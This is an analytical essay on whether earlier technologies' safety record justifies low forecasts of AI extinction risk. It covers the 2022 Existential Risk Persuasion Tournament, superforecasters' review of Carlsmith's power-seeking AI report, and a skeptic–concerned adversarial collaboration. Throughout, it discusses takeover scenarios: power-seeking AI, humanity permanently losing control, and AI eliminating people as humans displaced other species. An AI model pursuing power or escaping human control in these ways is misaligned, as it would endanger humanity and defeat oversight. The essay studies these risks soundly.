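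In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagree about the next decade. The AI 2027 group expects a radical transformation once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual growth that earlier technologies brought. According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement, both sides agree that alignment remains unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They also want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. If the abstract is accurate, Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the dangers in AI 2027 are real enough to guard against.

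### The pace of adoption

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that people are adopting AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But many of them used it rarely, and its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot is also much cheaper than buying a computer was.

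In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new model overnight, but those users may not do much with it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Alexander and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 76%, so the result depends heavily on what a survey counts as clinical use.

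ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof of unusually rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure mostly reflects curious early users, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. By their own distinction, user numbers are strong evidence of fast deployment but much weaker evidence that the way people work is changing fast.

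Software is a better test, because programmers took up AI early. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI writes 30% of the company's code. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI does very well on self-contained coding problems, but they judged in early 2025 that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and appeared modest. These claims are compatible, because writing code is only one step towards a useful product. The share of code that AI writes shows that programmers changed their habits within a few years, but it doesn't measure how much more useful software they produced.

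Economists also disagree about the pace. *We Must Act Now*, a 2026 statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates, reproduced in Platformer, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology that will probably transform the economy, but calls the claim about speed "really strong".

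AI methods have advanced quickly. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the supposed single prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project among the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Such progress doesn't contradict a theory of slow diffusion, but it matters to anyone who fears what a capable system could do before diffusion is complete.

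### Attackers don't have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he notes that more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He also likens AI's troubles to those of earlier technologies, which normally created bubbles, destroyed some jobs, and went through a dangerous period before regulation caught up. They also set off contests between attack and defence, such as locks against lockpicks, that settled into a new balance "without destroying the world".

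That last example, Thompson's paraphrase of Narayanan and Kapoor, is the closest this debate comes to an appeal to the safety record. Its strength as evidence about extinction depends on which contests between attackers and defenders are listed. The list includes locks and antivirus software but omits nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and the balance that exists comes from fear of retaliation.

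Thompson is much less confident about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and dangerous abilities that surprise even a model's developers. He thinks these justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how much society invests in resilience, not on the slow electrification of factories.

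Here Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people to report flaws. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have become an important part of defence. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption because criminals could use it, but it then dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

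These are closer comparisons for cyberattacks than electricity is, and they show that defenders can recover from a bad start. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers once had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could take down major websites. But deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, unlike a website outage that can be fixed the next day. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the practical difficulty of making one. They favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker has used AI.

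Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience to restricting models, partly because they think restrictions gain little time. They say that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. If they are right, the case for preparing is strong, but the preparations have to be ready within months of each advance. They describe the US government's efforts on resilience so far as "underwhelming" and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

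## The forecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a useful probability on extinction from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate that probability in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other risks. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than the experts did, and they had to explain why. If careful forecasters are sceptical because of the safety record of earlier technologies, that record should appear in those explanations.

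### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described its four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

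Accounts differ on how many people were in each group. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but also reports answers about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures must have been swapped, and there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists, and they are the "domain experts" in the AI results.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts, and they earned money for predicting the others' forecasts accurately. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and colleagues found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and that both groups did better than people with no incentive.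 But that experiment used near-term questions, and the tournament's headline figures are mostly the participants' own answers, which earned them nothing.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, though there were only five experts in that group. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small community that discusses forecasts a lot, so they could have done this without knowing more about AI.

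### What the two groups predicted

Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI, using the tournament's thresholds of 10% of humanity for a catastrophe and 5,000 survivors for extinction:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
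| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, but they still considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. Their estimate of 0.38% is about five times their figure for nuclear war and almost 90 times their figure for asteroids and other natural causes. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, at 4% against 2.13%. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians roughly suggests that they gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction and a nuclear one about 2%. This is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a technology like electricity. When the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share.

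The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes, about 0.004%. Karger, the research director of the institute that ran the tournament, thinks they agreed because asteroid impacts have a long record from which people can estimate a base rate. He also contrasts lightning, which kills a known number of people each year, with extinction from AI, for which he says there is no base rate. So he doesn't treat the safety record of other technologies as a base rate for AI.

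It is also unclear how seriously to take such small numbers. The institute put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Some of them chose the lowest number on the list. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. An employee who commented on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* expected a smaller effect on these two groups, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

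Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. No finite number of harmless technologies justifies that estimate. But 9 of 159 also gave zero for extinction from natural causes other than pandemics, although large asteroids sometimes hit the Earth, so some of the zeros may just be rounding.

### Which base rate?

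Each team summarised its discussions in a written rationale. Hadshar quotes nine teams on the risk from AI, and they rarely appeal explicitly to earlier technologies in the quoted passages. None of these passages mentions electricity or the printing press, and the internet comes up only as a system that AI might run or spread through. The quotations are a tiny part of five million words, so other participants may well have made the appeal, but it isn't among the main arguments in Hadshar's summary.

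Team 341 came closest to this argument. Some of its members thought killing nearly everyone would be so hard to organise that it was very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". They also cited "the base rate" as a reason to doubt that 10% of humanity would die. Neither passage gives a number or lists any cases.

If the forecasters were counting past technologies that caused human extinction, the base rate is zero on any interpretation, and the word "expansive" adds nothing. The word makes more sense if they were counting disasters that killed very large numbers of people, whatever the cause. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, though perhaps not within the tournament's five-year window, and neither world war reached that share. One such event in the past thousand years would suggest about an 8% chance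 of another by 2100. That isn't very low, and it is close to the superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe from any cause, but we can't infer from it how much of the risk comes from AI.

A still broader class would include other species, whose extinction rates can be high. Freitas-Groff's figures for large animals after humans arrived ranged from about 6% to half. Team 341's phrase therefore can't be literally true unless the team had already decided which classes to leave out. Team 339 didn't think there was a base rate to use, and warned that people tend to underestimate defence in very uncertain scenarios "without a base rate".

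Hadshar's summary gives much more space to the practical difficulty of killing everyone. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have twice the number of people needed to avoid extinction as the tournament defined it. Team 343 thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote places than to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither could threaten it.

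This argument does not rely on history. It works well for scenarios in which an AI kills people because they are in its way, but less well for those in which it changes the whole planet for some other purpose. Team 338 imagined an AI lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and team 343 imagined one cooling the Earth to suit its computers. Remote tribes would be no safer than anyone else in either case. The difficulty of killing everyone also supports a low forecast of extinction more than a low forecast of catastrophe, and it is irrelevant to whether people might survive but permanently lose control.

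Other sceptical arguments concerned what people would do. Some forecasters expected governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, and thought nobody would give an AI sole control of nuclear weapons. Team 337 cited people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions". This appeals to humanity's own record, which includes ice ages and plagues as well as inventions, rather than to that of a technology.

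Some teams used the history of technology to argue for more risk. A forecaster on team 337 wrote that armed forces tend to adopt new technologies without understanding them well, and concluded that AI was making nuclear war more likely. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 are better evidence for that worry than for a record of safety. Team 341 cited past attacks on computer systems to argue that hackers, criminals and hostile states would slow the development of advanced AI. That argument is about when advanced AI will arrive and doesn't show that it would be safe.

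Of the historical precedents, the superforecasters seem to have given the most weight to AI's own record of disappointment. Teams 336, 337 and 340 all noted that earlier predictions about advanced AI had been too optimistic, and team 336 mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that many others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier letdowns. In a passage quoted beneath Hadshar's post, he wrote that someone following the headlines would see AI as a field that had been overhyped for 75 years. This history resembles Miron's list of failed forecasts, but the superforecasters used it to argue that powerful AI was far away.

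Past technologies may also have influenced the forecasts without anyone citing them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave high forecasts for AI risk tended to do the same for nuclear and biological risks. Karger suggests that people hold a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone impressed by how much humanity has survived would give lower forecasts for every risk, even without mentioning electricity. But the same pattern would appear if some people were gloomier than others, and Karger says the tournament's data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

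### Assuming that general AI arrives

After the tournament the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports the medians for those who answered:

| Forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
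|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because fewer people answered this survey. Its question about human extinction was also worded slightly differently and did not repeat the 5,000 threshold.

Much of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubt that AGI would arrive in time, since their figure for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.225% to 1%, on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. Suppose for simplicity that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI exists by 2070. Then 0.225% is the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by 1%, which makes the chance of AGI by 2070 22.5%. Group medians don't have to fit together this neatly, but the calculation shows roughly how much of the low forecast could come from timing.

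The safety of electricity is no reason to think AGI will come late, so a harmless record can't justify that part of the forecast. It could only help justify the 1% chance that AGI kills everyone once it exists. By Laplace's rule, a forecaster would need about 260 harmless cases to reach the 0.38% in the main results. Nothing in the rationales suggests that anyone calculated their forecast this way, and the difficulty of killing eight billion people could explain a low number just as well.

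Someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement about danger, but is now confident that AGI will arrive well before 2070, should use their 1% estimate rather than 0.225% or 0.38%. That estimate rises to 3% by 2200, so the low numbers are also partly due to the 2100 cutoff.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked another group of superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power is an existential risk. The report breaks the risk into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published a comparison of their estimates with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking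 AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building it | 40% | 58% |
| It seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

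Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%. The superforecasters' multiply to about 0.2%, although their own overall estimate was 1%.

The probabilities of the first three premises multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters thought powerful AI that is hard to align was about twice as likely as Carlsmith did. The probabilities of the last three multiply to about 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Their scepticism is therefore almost entirely about what happens after such a system exists, because they expected people to contain it.

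The history of technology might be a reason to doubt that a very costly failure would grow into a loss of control, since people often notice that a product is dangerous and fix it before the harm spreads, as they eventually did with electrical wiring. But Carlsmith doesn't report the superforecasters making this argument. The outside evidence he mentions for being somewhat more sceptical of his own view is that academic economists and investors in financial markets don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

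Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only somewhat. He didn't find the written reviews persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where they have little track record. He also considers the last premise, that it would be an existential catastrophe for AI to take power from practically everyone permanently, largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters gave this premise a probability of 40%. Someone who thinks it is obviously true can accept the rest of their numbers and still reach a total two and a half times as high.

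Forecasters in the same project gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from AGI out of human control by 2200. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so the 6% doesn't contradict the 3% from the tournament's survey. But a reader who saw only the 0.38% would think superforecasters were much less worried than the other figures suggest.

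### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. In the first stage, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the domain experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on even this change, because events outside the tournament could have caused it and many experts dropped out. One commenter on the institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

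Several participants complained about the quality of the debate. In a comment reproduced beneath Hadshar's post, one said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion and that one member thought humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

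McCluskey blamed the tournament's design, because the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and he would have concentrated on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He saw little sign that either side knew much about AI that he didn't already know. Other participants disliked debating through written comments, since a reply could take more than a week and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that people had treated published estimates of 5% or 10% as the most extreme respectable view and avoided going higher.

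The choice of participants could have pushed the results in either direction. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning those who were available and willing. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so the most dismissive forecasters may be missing. He also suspects some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join.

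Karger responds to complaints about effort by saying that critics can always claim participants should have thought for longer. A smaller follow-up study in 2023 involved far more discussion of AI and still produced little agreement. Shallow debate is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though it is still a good reason to distrust any individual forecast from the tournament.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. The article suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly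 wrong.

That may be true, but someone who puts extinction at one in a million is equally safe from embarrassment. The worried participants misjudged opinion when they overestimated other people's concern, and they could still have been right about AI. The difference between their near and distant forecasts also has a simpler explanation. Someone can expect ordinary progress for three years and disaster in fifty, because the disaster depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

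### What the scores since 2022 have tested

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. The institute's short notice of the full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, calls this "overall performance parity".

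Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Expecting less change made the superforecasters less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which probably explains some of the tie.

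The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. It is an appeal to the record in its purest form. Such appeals are usually right, because most days are like the day before, but they can't predict the first case of anything. Scoring forecasts over three years without a rare disaster rewards people for ignoring that risk, whether or not they were right to.

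Superforecasters look worse on the speed of AI progress in more recent results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

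These results undermine the superforecasters' reason for thinking that AGI was far off. In the tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They also gave only a 2–3% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. When Karger discusses that disagreement, he mentions earlier technologies only to illustrate the uncertainty. Economists still can't say how much the internet has added to growth over the past 30 years, so he expects AI's contribution to be even harder to forecast.

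None of this tests whether AGI would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. A superforecaster could have been badly wrong about the mathematics olympiad and still be right that people will keep control of powerful AI, or that some people would survive losing control of it. The follow-up survey suggests that the disagreement between superforecasters and domain experts depends little on how fast they expect AI to advance. The experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' without any assumption about AGI, and still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

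## The follow-up debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

The 2022 tournament didn't explain why superforecasters and AI experts disagreed so much about extinction. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. It also quotes the participants at length, which makes it easier to see what part history played in the low forecasts.

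### The participants and their forecasts

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

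Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of their disagreement.

In this study, existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if it began before 2100 and kept either the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people and would not count if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt.

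| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public that spring. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, replaced the subtitle "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration" with "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", which fits the result.

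The groups were somewhat closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the medians on this question still differ by a factor of 32.

### What the skeptics took from history

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how the world works. The skeptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", which made rapid extinction seem unlikely to them. The historical comparisons that Rosenberg and colleagues list from the project are:

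- the Industrial Revolution;
- the rate at which species died out after humans arrived;
- earlier worries about destructive technology, such as the year 2000 bug;
- the economic growth that new technologies brought in other periods.

This list does not name electricity, though the last item could include it. None of the items is a count of technologies that turned out to be safe. The Industrial Revolution and past growth are evidence about how quickly technology changes a society. The year 2000 bug is the only item listed for the harm people feared from it, and people still disagree about why so little happened.

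A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake (all the names are aliases) gave the fullest list of failed alarms: the population bomb, the Halley's Comet scare, the year 2000 bug and nuclear war, though Blake admitted that nuclear war was still an open question. Blake offered these as examples of theories "grounded more in guesswork than math" that had sounded reasonable and then failed, and suspected that the case for AI doom was another. Like Miron's list, Blake's is evidence about the reliability of alarms rather than the safety of technology, and two of its four examples aren't about technology at all.

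Some skeptics came closer to appealing to the record when they described what they expected instead of catastrophe. One possibility was that AI would remain a tool and so resemble "technology like the internet in terms of its effects on the world". The internet's record is reassuring if AI remains a tool, but the two groups disagreed about whether it would. The skeptics also took seriously an unsafe future in which AI brings down civilisation and humanity later recovers.

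The concerned participants' summary of the skeptics' case included the argument that people had controlled other dangerous technologies. The concerned participants didn't find that history encouraging. Riley, for example, pointed out that the world had come close to nuclear war several times, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and that nuclear weapons had spread despite efforts to prevent it.

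### Inventions that speed up invention

A skeptic called Kim made the most direct appeal to past technologies. Many concerned participants expected AI to accelerate its own development. Kim replied that older technologies had done this too, but that "these positive feedback loops don't explode". Kim's examples were books, which made it easier to write more books; trucks, which carried the parts for more trucks; and computer chips, which helped engineers design better chips.

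Kim borrowed the distinction between subcritical and supercritical loops from nuclear physics. If each round of improvement makes possible a further round that is half as large, the total approaches twice the first improvement. If each round is instead 10% larger than the one before, the total grows without limit until something outside the loop stops it. Whether AI's help in building better AI leads to a runaway therefore depends on the size of each further round, which for books and trucks was evidently too small.

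Xander, from the concerned group, answered that the main limit on growth had always been the supply of inventors. A book helps an inventor, but raising another inventor takes about 20 years. AI that could do the inventing would remove that delay, because a company could add researchers by adding computers. Xander also disagreed about the history, arguing that for most of the past, larger populations produced more inventions, which supported still larger populations, and that growth sped up until this feedback loop weakened in the 1960s.

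Another skeptic, Dean, objected that data centres take years to build and that chip factories couldn't quickly expand their output even fivefold. This is a stronger reply than the list of older inventions, because these limits would slow AI in particular. But it only concerns how fast AI might improve, and a system that took thirty years to surpass people could still be dangerous.

### The species that humans displaced

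The concerned group began its argument with the large animals that died out as humans spread. It argued that if AI becomes much more capable than people, people will be in the same position as those animals.

A skeptic called Eve argued that engineers give AI systems limited goals, such as making a good number of paperclips within a set time and budget, so a system would have no reason to seize the whole planet. Wesley replied with a closer comparison, the other human species that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* emerged. Wesley argued that our ancestors didn't need unlimited goals to drive those species to extinction, because ordinary competition from a more capable rival was enough.

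Blake, a skeptic, asked who had ever tried to exterminate cockroaches from every inch of the Earth. One tournament team had made the same point about raccoons. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes. Claire, who had been comparing people to ants, thought humans might get rid of ants too if it took so few of their resources.

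Ike, another skeptic, accepted that an AI might kill people without meaning to, as humans have done to many species. That concession weakens the cockroach argument considerably. Hunting could threaten the mammoth without anyone wanting it extinct. Cockroaches have survived because they are small, breed quickly and live almost everywhere. People also live almost everywhere, as the skeptics often pointed out, but they breed slowly and depend on farmland that an AI might use for something else.

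The comparison with animal extinctions also has a statistical weakness. Humans are the only clear example of a newcomer far more intelligent than everything around it, so a hundred mammal extinctions that followed their arrival are not a hundred independent trials. People also design and test AI systems and decide whether to release them, while the extinct animals had no such control over humans. Neither the animal record nor the record of electricity can supply a precise probability for AI. But the animal record, unlike that of electricity, includes a contest between unequal minds, which is the feature of AI that worries the concerned group.

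One concerned participant treated the comparison as evidence that could be checked, and lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* and other human species was "substantially less bleak" than they had thought. Elsewhere Rosenberg and colleagues describe the same change more broadly, as a better understanding of how often non-human species died out after humans arose. They removed the link to the evidence to protect the participant's identity, so readers can't judge how good it was. The drop of about a quarter suggests that the comparison had substantially influenced the original forecast.

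Participants did not mention the safety of earlier technologies in any of their other reasons for changing their forecasts. A historical idea did lead one skeptic to raise their forecast, from 0.4% to 1.1%. This person worried that the period when AI is gaining control but isn't yet clearly superior could be a "Thucydides Trap", based on the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. The skeptic had also come to think that an AI might have no connection with people at all.

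### The argument over base rates

Pascal thought base rates were "not very helpful" if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Such growth would have no precedent in the record, so the record would be a poor guide to what followed. Blake, a skeptic asked to summarise the concerned forecasters' case, wrote that they considered the skeptics too attached to "irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines".

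Wesley's position was milder and harder to answer. Wesley argued that different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities, and that this should at least "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". For example, suppose AI belongs either with harmless technologies, which never cause extinction, or with smarter newcomers, which cause it half the time (Freitas-Groff's higher figure for large animals after humans arrived). A forecast of 0.12% then implies only about a one in 400 chance that the second comparison is right. With the lower figure of 6%, the chance is one in 50. Someone could think the animal comparison is probably wrong and still consider one in 400 too low.

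The calculation assumes that AI will surpass people before 2100. Many of the skeptics doubted this, so they could give a very low forecast for this century without rejecting the comparison with animals.

If disagreement between reference classes is a reason not to start at 0.1%, as Wesley argues, it is equally a reason not to start at 99%. But the concerned forecasters ended between 2.4% and 55%, while some skeptics had started at one in a million or below, so the argument applies mainly to the skeptics.

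The skeptics also placed the concerned group's arguments in a reference class. As Stella, a concerned participant, summarised it, arguments that run through several steps, with vague terms and no direct evidence, are often wrong. A reader commenting on the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online thought the concerned group had little choice but to argue this way, because skeptics can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another reader replied that this might be true, but that it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

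The first reader listed several things that have never happened. For example, nobody has built artificial general intelligence, and no highly deadly technology has been cheap and easy to copy. People have not yet tried these things, which explains why there has been no disaster of this kind. It would be a mistake to count them among the technologies that proved harmless.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

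Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics applied the maxim to the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

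Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how this changes the arithmetic. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for catastrophe, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for survival. With invented numbers, four failures at 20% each give a 0.16% chance of catastrophe, while three successes at 90% each give a 73% chance of survival, and so a 27% chance of catastrophe. Neither set of inputs looks unreasonable, yet the results are close to the two groups' opening medians. Someone who did both calculations carefully for the same events would get the same answer, but most people do only one, depending on what they expect to happen by default.

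Blake and Wesley argued about that default on a call. Wesley described a car with a jammed accelerator that keeps speeding up while the driver steers. An observer predicts that it won't crash because it hasn't crashed yet. Wesley thought the real disagreement was over the question "is this a stable situation or unstable one?" A clean record, which is good evidence about a car at a steady speed, is much weaker evidence about one that is still accelerating.

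Blake accepted the analogy up to a point and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting the location of the crash to within a tenth of a mile. Blake also found something "pre-Copernican" in the idea that the decisive moment would fall within the lifetimes of people now alive. This objection is sound if the date is random, because if extinction were equally likely in any of the next million years, the chance of its coming before 2100 would be under 0.01%. But the danger from a new technology starts when people build it, so the absence of nuclear war in earlier centuries was no reason to dismiss the risk of one in 1945.

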